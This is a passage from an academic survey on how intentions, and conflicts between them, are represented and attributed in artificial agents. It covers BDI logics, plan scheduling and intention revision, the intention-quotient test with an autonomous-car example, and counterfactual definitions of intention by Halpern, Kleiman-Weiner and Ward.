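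*A Representationalist Theory of Intention* (Konolige and Pollack, 1993) avoids these results by representing each intention separately. In effect, the agent has a list of sets of worlds, and it intends an outcome only if the set of worlds where that outcome holds is on the list. The robot can have I₁ and I₂ on its list without having I₁ ∩ I₂ there, so it can intend each task without intending the combination. A designer who wants consistent intentions must add the condition that at least one world belongs to every set on the list.

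This separation only partly resolves Goldstein's case of Susan and the 20 cathedrals. Susan could intend each visit without intending to make all 20. But she also intends to skip at least one cathedral, and no world belongs to all 21 sets, so she would still be inconsistent under the separate condition.

### Belief and commitment in the logics

Cohen and Levesque require an agent to choose only histories it considers possible. As under Bratman's strong consistency, the robot can therefore have both tasks as goals if it has the full map, but not if it has the incomplete one.

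Rao and Georgeff's condition is stricter, because *every* belief tree must contain a branch on which the agent achieves all that it intends. Suppose the robot has one belief tree in which the corridor is clear and another in which a crowd blocks it. The second tree has no branch on which the robot completes both tasks, so it can't intend to complete both, even with the full map. Rao and Georgeff also have branches for failed actions, so the designer could avoid this by using a single tree in which driving down the corridor may succeed or fail. What the robot can intend depends on whether its designer treats the crowd as an unknown fact or as a possible failure.

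In Rao and Georgeff's logic, a patient who goes to have a tooth filled, believing that it will hurt, needn't intend the pain. The logic allows extra intention trees that don't match any belief tree, and the filling may be painless in one of these. But the patient can't intend a painless filling, because no belief tree has a branch where that happens.

Rao and Georgeff also describe three kinds of agent that differ in when they drop an intention. A *blindly committed* agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A *single-minded* agent also drops the intention if it stops believing that success is possible, and an *open-minded* agent drops the intention if it no longer has the goal.

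These rules don't specify how to resolve a conflict. Suppose the robot is single-minded and intends both tasks, but then learns that the corridor is closed. It can still do either task on its own, so the rule requires it to keep both intentions, but the rest of the logic forbids it to have both. The axioms can't all hold in this situation, so the logic excludes it without determining which task the robot should give up. Rao and Georgeff leave to other work the question of how an agent should change its intentions in new circumstances.

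### How the programs work

A typical BDI agent responds to events, such as a request to deliver a parcel. It searches a library for a plan that handles the event and whose conditions hold according to its beliefs. It then adds the plan to its *intention base*, the set of programs it has committed to running. A plan may raise further goals as it runs, and the agent chooses plans for them in the same way.

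*Revising Conflicting Intention Sets in BDI Agents* (Shapiro, Sardina and colleagues, 2012) uses a family of languages called CAN, in which an intention can include backup plans. For example, an agent may intend to buy a laptop in a shop and, if that fails, to buy one on the web if it is online or by mail order if it isn't. This is close to Ginet's conditional reading of the man with the fallen tree, on which the man saws up the tree only if levering fails. The agent has one intention to get a laptop, and its alternative plans don't conflict because it never runs two of them at once.

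Intentions that serve different goals can conflict. Winikoff, in *A Formal Framework for Reasoning about Goal Interactions*, calls agent platforms "surprisingly naive" about how goals affect each other. Khan and Lespérance, in *Logical Foundations for a Rational BDI Agent Programming Language (Extended Version)*, attribute this partly to efficiency. Even in languages that represent goals as outcomes to achieve, an agent selects a plan without considering its other intentions, so the plan may be inconsistent with them.

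Many of these programs also lack the information needed to check. As Shapiro and colleagues point out, a goal in CAN and many similar systems is only a label the program uses to look up plans. The program can't work out from the labels "get laptop" and "get printer" whether it can afford both. It also can't represent beliefs about the future, so it can't record that it will run out of money. The use of labels also limits how much an analyst can learn about an agent's intentions by reading its code. A label such as "protect pedestrian" shows what the programmer meant a plan to do, but the plan may do something else.

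### Choosing plans that fit together

A *goal-plan tree* shows the ways an agent could achieve a goal. Each goal branches into alternative plans, and each plan branches into steps, some of which may be goals with alternative plans of their own. The agent has to choose one plan for each goal it reaches and complete all of that plan's steps.

Suppose the office robot has a new pair of tasks, to deliver a parcel and to take a box of paper to the recycling room. It can carry either load in its basket or pull it on a trolley. It has one basket and one trolley, and each holds only one load at a time. With two plans for each task, there are 2 × 2 = 4 combinations:

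| | Paper in the basket | Paper on the trolley |
|---|---|---|
| **Parcel in the basket** | Both need the basket | Compatible |
| **Parcel on the trolley** | Compatible | Both need the trolley |

The two goals are compatible, but a robot that chooses a plan for each one separately may choose the basket for both. It could remove the conflict without giving up either task by moving one load to the trolley.

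Checking every combination of plans soon becomes impractical. Ten tasks with two plans each have 1,024 combinations, and subgoals add more. *Detecting & Avoiding Interference Between Goals in Intelligent Agents* (Thangarajah, Padgham and Winikoff, 2003) had the agent work with summaries instead. Each summary lists the requirements and effects of a goal or plan. It separates *definite* effects, which occur whichever plans the agent chooses, from *potential* effects, which occur only with some of them.

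The robot's parcel has to stay in the basket from loading to delivery. Filling the basket with paper is a potential effect of the recycling task, since the robot could use the trolley instead. The robot can therefore detect a possible conflict from the summaries before it has chosen a plan for the paper. If filling the basket were a definite effect, changing plans wouldn't help, and the robot would have to delay the recycling to protect the parcel. Thangarajah and colleagues avoid interference by scheduling goals and plans in this way.

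In the worst case, the summaries grow exponentially with the number of goals and plans. *Theoretical and Experimental Results on the Goal-Plan Tree Problem* (Shaw, Farwer and Bordini, 2008) instead translates the tree into a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places as steps occur. This makes summaries unnecessary but doesn't guarantee that the agent will find a compatible set of plans faster.

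### Choosing an order

Now suppose that the trolley is broken, so the robot has to use the basket for both tasks. Each plan has three steps: load the basket, drive to the destination and unload. A BDI agent can switch between its intentions after any step. If it keeps the steps of each plan in order, it can combine the two plans in

6! / (3! × 3!) = 20

ways, because it only has to decide which three of the six positions go to the parcel.

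Only two of these 20 orders work. The robot can finish with the parcel before loading the paper, or finish with the paper before loading the parcel. In the other 18, it tries to put one load in the basket while the other is still there. A robot that alternated between its intentions would fail at the second step, even though its goals are compatible and each plan would work on its own.

Whether a set of intentions conflicts can depend on how well the agent schedules them. An agent that plans ahead may reliably complete a set of intentions that an agent following a fixed rule, such as working on each intention in turn, can't. Shapiro and colleagues allow for this by leaving open what it means for an agent to execute its intentions successfully.

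Listing every order is feasible for two short plans but not for long ones. Two ten-step plans have 184,756 possible orders. Yao, Logan and Thangarajah proposed in 2014 that agents use *Monte Carlo tree search*, which simulates possible continuations and favours the next choice that has led to the best results. After the robot has loaded the parcel, every simulated continuation that begins by loading the paper fails, while some that begin by driving to the parcel's destination succeed. The robot therefore learns to continue with the parcel without examining every order.

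Scheduling can't remove every conflict. It doesn't help the robot with the incomplete map complete its original pair of tasks, and a purchasing agent without enough money for two items can't buy both by changing the order.

### Revising a set of intentions

Shapiro and colleagues consider a purchasing agent with $1,700 that intends to buy a laptop and a printer. It has already chosen a Sony laptop from the shop. The Sony may cost up to $1,700, and the printer will cost between $300 and $500. The agent could instead buy a Lenovo from the shop for at most $1,000, or a laptop on the web for at most $800.

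If the agent can only drop intentions, it has to give up either the laptop or the printer. If it can also change its plans, it can switch to the Lenovo, since the two purchases will then cost at most $1,500. With only $1,400, it would have to buy the laptop on the web.

Shapiro and colleagues rank the possible revisions in three steps:

1. They prefer sets of intentions that would succeed in more environments, where an environment determines which outside events occur, such as changes in price. One set beats another only if it succeeds wherever the other does and in at least one further environment.
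2. Among the sets that no other set beats, and that have some chance of success, they prefer those that keep the most top-level goals.
3. Among those, they prefer the sets that change the agent's existing plans least.

The agent with $1,700 chooses the Lenovo because of the third step. Buying on the web would also leave enough money for the printer, but the agent would have to abandon its plan to buy from the shop. Switching to the Lenovo changes only a choice lower in the goal-plan tree, so the agent keeps more of the work it has already done.

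An agent that intends nothing can't fail, so the first step would favour giving up every intention. To prevent this, Shapiro and colleagues leave the empty set out of the comparison and let the agent drop all its intentions only if none has any chance of success.

The first step can still make an agent too cautious. Suppose the office robot has committed to the middle route for delivering its parcel and reaching its charger, and can revise its intentions only by dropping one. It would complete both tasks in 55 percent of cases. If it intended only to deliver the parcel, it would succeed in all those cases and another 5 percent. The smaller set therefore beats the larger one, and the robot gives up one of its tasks even though it had a better than even chance of completing both.

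An agent may have to drop an intention even when it conflicts with no other. Shapiro and colleagues prove that if some of the agent's intentions, taken together, are certain to succeed, then the intentions it keeps after a revision are also certain to succeed together. Suppose a robot intends to switch on a light, which never fails, and to deliver a parcel, which might fail. If it revises its intentions, it has to give up the delivery, even though switching on the light doesn't hinder it.

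Shapiro and colleagues recognize that their ranking can give counterintuitive results, and note that a designer could rank by the number of goals first. The agent would then be bold instead of cautious, and would keep both of its tasks even if it had only a one in a thousand chance of completing them together. A designer could avoid both extremes by giving the agent probabilities and values for its goals. If each of the robot's tasks were worth 1, it would keep both and take the middle route. Shapiro and colleagues chose a ranking without numbers because BDI languages usually give programmers no way to enter them. They present their method, which they had not yet implemented, as a standard for how agents ought to revise their intentions.

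Counting goals treats them all as equally important, so an agent might drop one urgent task to keep two trivial ones. It also ignores how much of each task remains. *Towards Quantifying the Completeness of BDI Goals* (Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, 2014) proposes a way to measure an agent's progress on each goal, so that the agent can consider it when choosing between conflicting intentions. Progress is a good reason to continue if it means the agent can finish with little further effort, but the effort already made is not a reason in itself, as Tenenbaum points out about Larry and his $200 of football equipment.

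### Keeping goals that conflict

Dropping a goal may be a mistake if the conflict is temporary. Some designs therefore let an agent have conflicting goals but require it to commit only to compatible ones. Goals in these designs are more like desires than intentions.

The BOID architecture, which Broersen, Dastani and colleagues introduced in 2001, adds obligations to an agent's beliefs, intentions and desires. Each component proposes conclusions, and the designer ranks the components to settle conflicts. For example, an agent may want a hotel room near a conference but have an obligation to book a cheap one, when no nearby room is cheap. A selfish agent ranks its desires above its obligations and books the nearby room, while a social agent does the opposite and books the cheap one. If the designer ranks existing intentions above both desires and obligations, the agent keeps a booking it has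 already decided on.

*Goals in Conflict* (van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Meyer, 2009) allows an agent to have two contradictory goals without having the impossible goal of achieving both, and so gives up agglomeration for goals. It uses *default logic* for conditional goals, in which a rule applies unless something contradicts it. If two rules conflict, applying one blocks the other, so the same rules can produce several sets of compatible goals for the agent to choose from.

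An agent can make that choice by priority. Khan and Lespérance rank the agent's goals and ensure that the goals and plans it adopts are consistent with each other. In such a design, a goal that conflicts with a more important one can become inactive, and the agent returns to it if circumstances change. For instance, if the robot with the incomplete map ranked delivering the parcel above reaching the charger, it would intend only to deliver the parcel. If it then learned about the middle route, it could intend to do both.

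The designer also has to decide what happens when a more important goal becomes achievable after the agent has committed to another. Suppose the robot is on its way to the charger when someone gives it an urgent parcel, and it doesn't have time to both charge and deliver the parcel. An agent that always optimizes its intentions would turn back to deliver the parcel, while a more committed agent would carry on to the charger. Frequent switching could leave the robot with neither task done, but refusing to switch could make it miss a delivery that matters far more than the charge. Bratman's advice on when to reconsider applies here too, but the designer has to turn it into a rule that a program can follow.

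## Testing a policy against one intended outcome at a time

Agents that learn their behaviour usually store no intentions. Cano Córdoba and colleagues designed the intention-quotient for such agents, as part of a test meant mainly for use after an accident. The test covers one outcome at a time. They left the problem of agents with several conflicting intentions to future work, and Cano Córdoba still listed it there when he restated the method in 2025. However, an analyst can run the test once for each goal and use the scores to examine a conflict between goals.

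### How the test works

The analyst needs a Markov decision process, the agent's policy, and the set of states that make up the outcome, such as all the states in which a car has hit a pedestrian. For each state s, a program called a probabilistic model checker works out three chances of eventually reaching the outcome: Pπ(s) under the agent's own policy, Pmax(s) under the policy most likely to reach it, and Pmin(s) under the policy least likely to. The *intention-quotient* is

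ρ(s) = (Pπ(s) − Pmin(s)) / (Pmax(s) − Pmin(s))

An agent scores 1 if it does all it can to bring about the outcome and 0 if it does all it can to prevent it. Cano Córdoba and colleagues would accept only a score of 1 as evidence of intention if agents knew everything about their surroundings. They accept somewhat lower scores because real agents have imprecise sensors, limited computing power and mistaken models of other people.

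The denominator, Pmax(s) − Pmin(s), is the *scope of agency*, σ(s). It matters because the quotient can be high even when the agent has little influence over the outcome. If a skidding car will hit a wall with a probability of 0.95 if it brakes and 0.97 if it doesn't, a car that doesn't brake scores 1 for hitting the wall, even though braking would have lowered the probability by only 0.02.

To judge a whole sequence of states, or *trace*, the analyst averages the scope over the states and averages the quotients, weighted by scope. Suppose a car's quotient is 0.9 in a state where its scope is 0.8, and 0.1 in a state where its scope is 0.2. The plain average of the quotients is 0.5, but the weighted average is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Braking at the last moment, when it hardly helps, therefore lowers the car's weighted average only slightly.

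Since the scope times the quotient is just Pπ − Pmin, the weighted average simplifies to

ρ(τ) = Σ(Pπ(s) − Pmin(s)) / Σ(Pmax(s) − Pmin(s))

where both sums run over the states of the trace τ. States in which the agent has no influence add nothing to either sum, so they leave the quotient alone. They do lower the average scope, though, so an analyst who includes many of them may get no verdict where a shorter trace would have given one.

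Reaching a verdict requires thresholds. Cano Córdoba and colleagues first required an average scope of at least 0.5. If a policy met that condition, they took a quotient of 0.75 or more as evidence of intentional behaviour towards the outcome, and a quotient of 0.25 or less as evidence of non-intentional behaviour. They classed any other result as "not enough evidence". The method also works with other thresholds, and a criminal court might want stricter ones than a civil court.

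If the original trace gives no verdict, the analyst adds *counterfactual* traces, which follow similar events under somewhat different conditions. An expert can propose them by asking, for example, what would have happened if the pedestrian had been visible earlier. A program can produce them by varying chosen features of the scene. Each new trace must still end in the outcome, and each of its steps must be possible, but it needn't be one the agent's policy would produce. The analyst pools the scores from all the traces and keeps adding traces until there is a verdict or the number of traces reaches a limit.

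### The car and the pedestrian

Cano Córdoba and colleagues applied this test to the scene with the slippery road and the parked truck, in which the car hits the pedestrian who steps onto the crossing. They compared the car's policy only with policies that don't stop the car when there is no pedestrian within 15 metres, because a car that never moves would be an unrealistic standard of caution.

On the original trace, the car had a quotient of 0.73 and a scope of only 0.18. It drove almost as if it were trying to hit the pedestrian, but its choices on that road had little effect on the risk, so the test was inconclusive. Counterfactual traces were then added five at a time. These differed in where the slippery stretch began and ended, how slippery it was, how readily the pedestrian stepped in front of cars, and whether the truck was there.

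| Traces | Intention-quotient | Scope of agency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| 11 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 21 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The rows from 6 traces on are averages over five repetitions, and reaching 21 traces took a little over five minutes. At that point the scope met its threshold and the test found evidence that the car was trying to hit the pedestrian. The quotient had passed 0.75 with the first batch, so most of the extra traces served to find situations in which the car had a real choice. Stopping as soon as the scores meet the thresholds is risky for borderline agents, because an unusual batch could push one over the thresholds.

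They also compared this car with two others, all three written by hand. The first heads for the end of the street and hits the pedestrian if it gets the chance, the second is reckless and ignores him, and the third drives cautiously. The three cars were practically impossible to tell apart on the original trace. With counterfactual traces, the first ended with a quotient of 0.86 and a scope of 0.52 after 21 traces, slightly above the averages in the table. The cautious car ended with 0.14 and 0.50 after 26. The reckless car still had no verdict after 100 traces, with a quotient of 0.53 and a scope of 0.64.

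These results match how the cars were designed, which is encouraging, but the demonstration is small. None of the cars had learned its policy, and nobody compared the scores with human observers' judgments of the same driving.

The reckless car's result is the most useful for thinking about several goals. Its scope is well above the threshold and its quotient seems to have settled, so another hundred traces would probably not produce a verdict. The analyst has still learned that the car's driving neither seeks out nor avoids the pedestrian. But an agent that cares a great deal about the outcome, and also about something else, can get a middling score too.

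The first car already had two goals, since it also aimed to reach the end of the street. It could pursue the pedestrian with little effect on that goal, and its quotient stayed high. The office robot's two tasks compete much more.

### The robot's two tasks

Cano Córdoba and colleagues didn't apply their test to cases like the robot's, so the calculations from here on are not theirs. The robot makes its only real choice at the start, when it picks a route, so testing that state is enough. The best route for the parcel gives a 0.9 chance of delivering it in time and the worst gives 0.1, so the scope is 0.8. The middle route gives 0.6, so its quotient is (0.6 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.625. The figures for the charger are the same.

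| Outcome tested | Direct | Middle | Charger-first | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel in time | 1 | 0.625 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Charger in time | 0 | 0.625 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Both | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Neither | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Both or neither | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |

A robot on the middle route gets no verdict for either the parcel or the charger. If the analyst tests for *both*, the same robot scores 1 with a scope of 0.55, which is enough for a finding of intention. This is strange because in Rao and Georgeff's logic, and in most people's view, an agent that intends to do both tasks also intends to do each of them. The test finds the joint intention without the separate ones because, when it scores the parcel alone, it compares the middle route with a route that has almost no chance of reaching the charger.

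An analyst who suspects two goals should therefore test them together as well as separately. For the joint test, the model's states have to record which tasks the robot has finished, because the robot delivers the parcel in one place and charges in another, and never does both at once.

But testing combinations can also give high scores to implausible aims. The middle route scores 1 for "both or neither" as well, with a scope of 0.9, so on these figures the test gives higher confidence that the robot is trying to do both tasks or neither than that it is trying to do both. Nobody would build a robot with that aim, and it scores so well only because the other two routes always complete exactly one task. The test can show whether a policy suits an outcome the analyst has proposed, but not whether that outcome is a sensible one to propose.

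The scores also depend on which policies the analyst includes in the comparison. Suppose the robot could switch itself off at the start and so have no chance of doing either task. Even though it would never do this, including the option would lower the worst chance of delivering the parcel from 0.1 to 0 and raise the middle route's quotient from 0.625 to 0.6 / 0.9, or about 0.67.

An analyst could use this freedom to compare the middle route only with routes that give the robot at least an even chance of reaching its charger. That excludes the direct route, so the best remaining chance of delivering the parcel is 0.6 and the worst is 0.1. The middle route now scores 1 for the parcel, and the scope of 0.5 just meets the threshold. If she instead compares it only with routes that give at least an even chance of delivering the parcel, it scores 1 for the charger too. This method is close to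 Bratman's filter, with the intention to charge ruling out the direct route in the first comparison. However, she has to assume one intention to find the other. If she has no independent reason to think the robot intends to charge, she learns only what it would be doing if it had that intention.

*Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler measure that handles several goals more easily. It estimates the agent's chance of fulfilling each goal on a list, given how the agent usually behaves, and attributes an intention to fulfil every goal whose chance reaches a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the robot on the middle route counts as intending both to deliver the parcel and to reach the charger, since it has a 0.6 chance of each. For about thirty steps in a cooking game, one agent counted as intending to cook in each of two pots,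 before it used one of them. The paper also lists a conflicting intention among the possible reasons why an agent fails to do what the measure predicts.

The drawback is that an agent can be likely to reach a goal without doing anything to reach it. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues found that an agent making random moves scored high in a few states, because almost any behaviour there would eventually fulfil one of the goals. The agent spent less than a thousandth of its time in such states. The intention-quotient handles this better when even a policy aimed at avoiding the goal would probably reach it, since the scope is then small.

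### Switching between goals

The middle route is a compromise. Suppose the robot instead switches between routes, taking the direct route if the parcel is marked urgent and the charger-first route otherwise. Its quotient for the parcel is 1 in the first situation and 0 in the second. If the analyst examines equal numbers of both situations, with equal scope, the average quotient is 0.5 for both the parcel and the charger.

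That score is nearly the same as the reckless car's, even though the robot has a clear rule about what comes first. An analyst could see the rule in the separate quotients, which are all 1 or 0, whereas a robot that always compromised would score 0.625 every time. So an analyst who gets a middling average should look at the individual scores before concluding anything, and check whether the high ones have something in common, such as an urgent parcel.

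A split like this can't appear within a single run that follows the robot's policy, because the chance of success in each state already reflects everything the robot will do later. If the robot were going to abandon the parcel halfway for no good reason, its chance of delivering it would be below the maximum from the start, and its quotient would be below 1. Once a policy scores 1 for a goal, it keeps scoring 1 for as long as the robot's choices can still affect whether the goal is achieved.

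For the same reason, the test doesn't penalize an agent for doing one thing at a time. For example, the robot that has only a basket has to deliver a parcel and a box of paper. If it has no deadline and nothing can go wrong, it is certain to deliver the paper eventually, so it scores 1 for the paper even while it is carrying the parcel.

An agent may also be undecided. Suppose the woman who likes Paris and London equally is going to toss a coin to choose between them. Before the toss, she has an even chance of ending up in either city, and could have made sure of either or avoided both, so she scores 0.5 for each. She scores 1 for "Paris or London", which is the intention Bratman would say she has at that stage. After the toss, she scores 1 for one city and 0 for the other, if the model's states record how the coin landed.

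An average over the whole period would blur this change. The 2025 restatement of the method avoids this problem by adding a definition of commitment. An agent is committed to an outcome if, from some point on, its quotient stays high in every state where success is neither almost impossible nor almost certain. By this definition, the woman is committed to Paris once the coin comes up for Paris, however long she hesitated before.

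### Goals that exclude each other

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) defines two goals as incompatible when no history satisfies both. Under any policy, the chances of reaching two such goals can't add up to more than 1. The test's formula turns this into a limit on the scores. The agent's chance of reaching a goal is Pmin plus the quotient times the scope, and Pmin is never negative, so for incompatible goals A and B

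ρA × σA + ρB × σB ≤ 1

If the agent can guarantee either goal and can also avoid either, both scopes are 1 and the two quotients add up to at most 1, so they can't both reach 0.75. The quotients then behave like Goldstein's degrees of intention, which also add up to at most 1 for incompatible aims.

The man who intends to play basketball and to finish his paper is in roughly this position, if he would certainly succeed at whichever he chose. Whatever he ends up doing, the test won't show that he intends both. If he plays, he scores 1 for playing and 0 for the paper, the same as a man who never meant to write it. He differs from that man in what he has told his friends and his editor, but this affects the test result only if it changes his chances of playing or finishing.

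When the agent has less control, both goals can pass. Suppose gambling gives Britney a 0.5 chance of the doughnut and a 0.5 chance of the cookie, while not gambling gives her no chance of either. Her quotient is 1 for each prize, and the scope of 0.5 is just enough. The test therefore attributes to her two intentions that can't both succeed, as Duijf and colleagues do. At odds of 0.7 to 0.3, the quotients are still 1, but the scope for the less likely prize is only 0.3, so the test no longer attributes to her an intention to get it. It seems strange that the odds should matter so much when her reasons and her choice are the same.

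The video-game player, by contrast, fails the test for both targets. Playing both games lowers his chance of hitting target 1 from 0.3 to 0.21, which gives a quotient of 0.21 / 0.3 = 0.7 and a scope of 0.3. Both are below the thresholds of 0.75 and 0.5, and the figures for target 2 are the same. Making the games easier or harder doesn't help. If his chance in each game is p, the quotient is 1 − p and the scope is p, so the quotient reaches 0.75 only if p is at most 0.25, but the scope reaches 0.5 only if p is at least 0.5.

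Playing both games is the best he can do to hit *one or other* of the targets, so he scores 1. That is one of the intentions Bratman suggests for him, although the scope of 0.42 is still too small for a verdict. The result won't persuade McCann, because the test assumes that someone who intends to hit target 1 will do nearly whatever is best for hitting it, and McCann argues that the player can have that intention and still divide his efforts.

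### What the test assumes about rational agents

That assumption links the test to the expected-utility version of practical consistency, which requires a single available action that gives every intention its best chance of success. If the agent can affect a goal, a policy gives that goal its best chance exactly when the policy's quotient for that goal is 1. So if one policy scores 1 for several goals, those goals are practically consistent.

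Under the strict definition, which Cano Córdoba and colleagues apply to agents with perfect knowledge, no agent can therefore show evidence of practically inconsistent intentions. Duijf and colleagues treat practical consistency as a norm that an agent can break, but the strict test makes it a condition for seeming to have the intentions at all. Under this test, an agent that breaks the norm seems to lack one or all of its intentions, rather than seeming irrational.

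Lower thresholds allow some compromise. At 0.6 the robot on the middle route would count as intending each task, but at 0.75 it doesn't. Choosing a threshold is much like deciding what fraction of her best chance an agent may give up for another intention, a question about rationality that had no obvious answer. Cano Córdoba and colleagues chose their threshold to allow for imperfect knowledge. The 2025 restatement adds that an agent may also fall short of the best policy for one goal because of imperfect training, an inaccurate model of the environment, or a trade-off among several goals. These reasons require different amounts of tolerance. A well-trained robot with accurate sensors should come close to the best policy for its only goal, while an equally good robot with two goals may fall far short of the best policy for each.

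The result also depends on the relative importance of the goals. If the robot maximizes total expected utility and its two tasks are equally valuable, it takes the middle route and scores 0.625 for the charger. If the parcel is worth twice as much, it takes the direct route and scores 0, which is evidence against an intention to charge under the test. But charging still affects the robot's choice, because it would have taken another route if one had offered the same chance of delivering the parcel and a better chance of charging.

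### Side effects

The test can also find intentions the agent doesn't have. Suppose a cleaner has just mopped the hall on the direct route, so that a robot is certain to leave tracks if it goes that way and leaves none if it takes either of the other routes. A robot that intends only to deliver its parcel takes the direct route. It scores 1 for leaving tracks, with a scope of 1. The test therefore gives stronger evidence that the robot meant to dirty the floor than that it meant to deliver the parcel, for which the scope is 0.8.

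In the same way, when two goals compete strongly, pursuing one tends to look like an intention to fail at the other. The best policy for reaching an outcome is the worst for avoiding it, so the quotient for avoiding an outcome is always 1 minus the quotient for reaching it. The robot on the direct route scores 0 for reaching the charger and therefore 1 for missing it. Taken at face value, that score means the robot is trying to run its battery down.

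Counterfactual scenarios can expose the mistake if they separate the goal from the side effect. If the cleaner mops the charger-first route instead, a robot that cares about its parcel still goes direct and now scores 0 for leaving tracks, while a robot that likes dirtying floors changes its route. Bratman checks the marathon runner's intentions in a similar way, by noting that he isn't looking for ways to wear out his shoes. But the analyst has to think of the right scenario, since changing how often the recipient's door is shut, for example, wouldn't affect the tracks. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) instead tests whether the agent would still have had reason to choose its policy if the outcome had been guaranteed anyway.

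### What the agent believes

Counterfactual scenarios are less helpful when the agent is mistaken about its surroundings. In Cano Córdoba's example, a car's camera misreads 30 speed-limit signs as 80. The car drives at 80 in every 30 zone, so the test classifies its speeding as intentional, although it is trying to keep to the limit. He accepts this result for the purpose of holding someone accountable, because the speeding is systematic and, for other people on the road, no different from speeding on purpose.

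This defence works less well for conflicts between intentions, because whether two intentions conflict often depends on what the agent believes. For example, the robot whose map leaves out the busy corridor sets off on the direct route because it knows of no way to do both tasks. An analyst with a complete map calculates that the robot could have had a 0.55 chance of doing both, and that its quotient for doing both is 0. The scope is large enough for a verdict, so the result counts as evidence that the robot wasn't trying to do both. If she used the robot's own map, the scope would be 0 and there would be no verdict.

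Using the robot's map would be fairer, but she can't infer the map from the policy. A second robot might know about the corridor and take the direct route because its parcel is worth twice as much as its charge. The two robots choose the same route and get the same scores, although only the first believes it can't do both tasks.

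## Reading intentions from the reasons for an action

If someone else had been certain to dirty the wet floor anyway, the robot that left tracks on it would still have had a reason to take that route, because its parcel would still have needed delivering. If a colleague had been certain to deliver the parcel anyway, the robot would have had no reason to go. So the robot went to deliver the parcel, and the tracks were a side effect.

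In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) turned this idea into a definition. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of his action if he would have acted differently had the action not affected that outcome. They work out what he would have done by assuming that he assigns a probability to each way the world might be and a utility to each way things might turn out, and that he maximizes expected utility.

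Let a be the agent's action, a′ an alternative, and Y a set of things his action might affect, such as whether the parcel arrives. U(a) is the expected utility of a. U(a′, Yₐ) is the expected utility of a′ if everything in Y still turned out as it would have under a. The set Y passes the test if, for some alternative a′,

U(a) ≤ U(a′, Yₐ)

The agent intends to affect everything in Y if Y passes the test and no smaller set within Y does. The second condition excludes side effects. For example, the parcel and the tracks would pass together, but the parcel also passes alone, so the tracks are excluded as a side effect.

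The test uses sets of outcomes because an agent may have more than one sufficient reason to act. In one of the paper's examples, Louis plants a bomb where two people are having lunch, and each death is worth 50 to him. If one of them were certain to die anyway, he would still gain 50 from the other's death, so testing each death separately would suggest that he intended neither. He would have no reason to plant the bomb only if both were certain to die anyway, so the smallest set that passes the test contains both deaths.

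### Several reasons for one act

Ward and colleagues build on this definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. In their example, Alice donates to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction. She wouldn't donate for any one of these benefits alone. The charity also signs her up for its newsletter.

The original example has no numbers, but suppose helping is worth 4 to Alice, looking good 3 and the deduction 3, and that donating costs her 5. Donating is then worth 4 + 3 + 3 − 5 = 5, and keeping the money is worth 0. The table shows what keeping the money would be worth if she were certain to get some of the benefits anyway.

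| Benefits guaranteed | Value of keeping the money | As good as donating? |
|---|---|---|
| Helping | 4 | No |
| Looking good | 3 | No |
| Deduction | 3 | No |
| Helping and looking good | 7 | Yes |
| Helping and deduction | 7 | Yes |
| Looking good and deduction | 6 | Yes |
| All three | 10 | Yes |

No single benefit passes, but every pair does. Each benefit belongs to a pair that passes, so Alice intends all three. She doesn't intend to get the newsletter. It is worth nothing to her, so any set that passes with the newsletter in it also passes without it.

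Agglomeration fails under this definition. Alice intends each benefit and any two of them together, but not all three together, because the set of three contains smaller sets that pass. If donating cost only 2, each benefit would be reason enough on its own. Alice would still donate with any two benefits guaranteed, so the smallest set that passes would contain all three. Oddly, then, she intends the three together when any one would be enough, but not when she needs more than one. The benefits don't conflict, since a single donation brings her all of them. Agglomeration fails because the definition selects the fewest outcomes that would remove her reason to act if guaranteed, and these needn't include everything she acts for.

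### What the act is compared with

The verdict also depends on which alternatives the analyst considers, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the *reference set*. In their example, a philanthropist named Daniel values each school and each clinic he supports at 1. He can fund a programme that supports five schools and four clinics, or one that supports two schools and five clinics. Each costs him 1 to run, so the first is worth 8 to him and the second 6. He chooses the first.

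Suppose the analyst compares Daniel's choice with the other programme. If the five schools were certain anyway, the other programme would be worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, so the schools pass on their own. If the four clinics were certain instead, it would be worth only 2 + 4 − 1 = 5, so the clinics do not pass. Daniel therefore intends to support schools but not clinics, although he cares about both equally. If the analyst compares his choice only with doing nothing, neither passes alone, and he intends to support both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner prefer the comparison with doing nothing in this case, and suggest that reference sets should normally contain a default action or an action that is appropriate from some relevant point of view.

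The choice of alternatives also matters for the office robot. If its tasks are worth 1 each, the middle route is worth 1.2. Suppose the parcel had the same 0.6 chance of arriving in time whichever way the robot went. The charger-first route would then be worth 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5, more than the middle route's 1.2, so the robot on the middle route intends to deliver the parcel. The same calculation for the direct route shows that it also intends to reach the charger. Since each task passes the test alone, the robot doesn't intend the two together. But if the analyst compares the middle route only with standing still, guaranteeing the 0.6 chance for one task makes standing still worth just 0.6. Only the pair passes, so the robot intends both tasks together.

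Either way, the robot intends each task, which the intention-quotient test failed to show. Whether it also has the combined intention depends on the analyst's choice of comparison, so this method can't settle the dispute about agglomeration.

### Outcomes the agent can't influence

A surgeon who operates on a cancer patient intends to affect whether the patient lives, but he doesn't intend the patient's death, even if the operation is likely to cause it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add the condition that an agent intends a particular result only if it is the best of the results he thinks his action might have.

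Ward and colleagues illustrate two faults in this condition with an algorithm that recommends videos. The algorithm does well when the user watches, and it chooses videos for that purpose. It does best when the user happens to fall asleep with the app running, which it can't influence. Under the condition, the algorithm intends the user to fall asleep. It also doesn't intend the user to watch while awake, even though that is why it chose the video.

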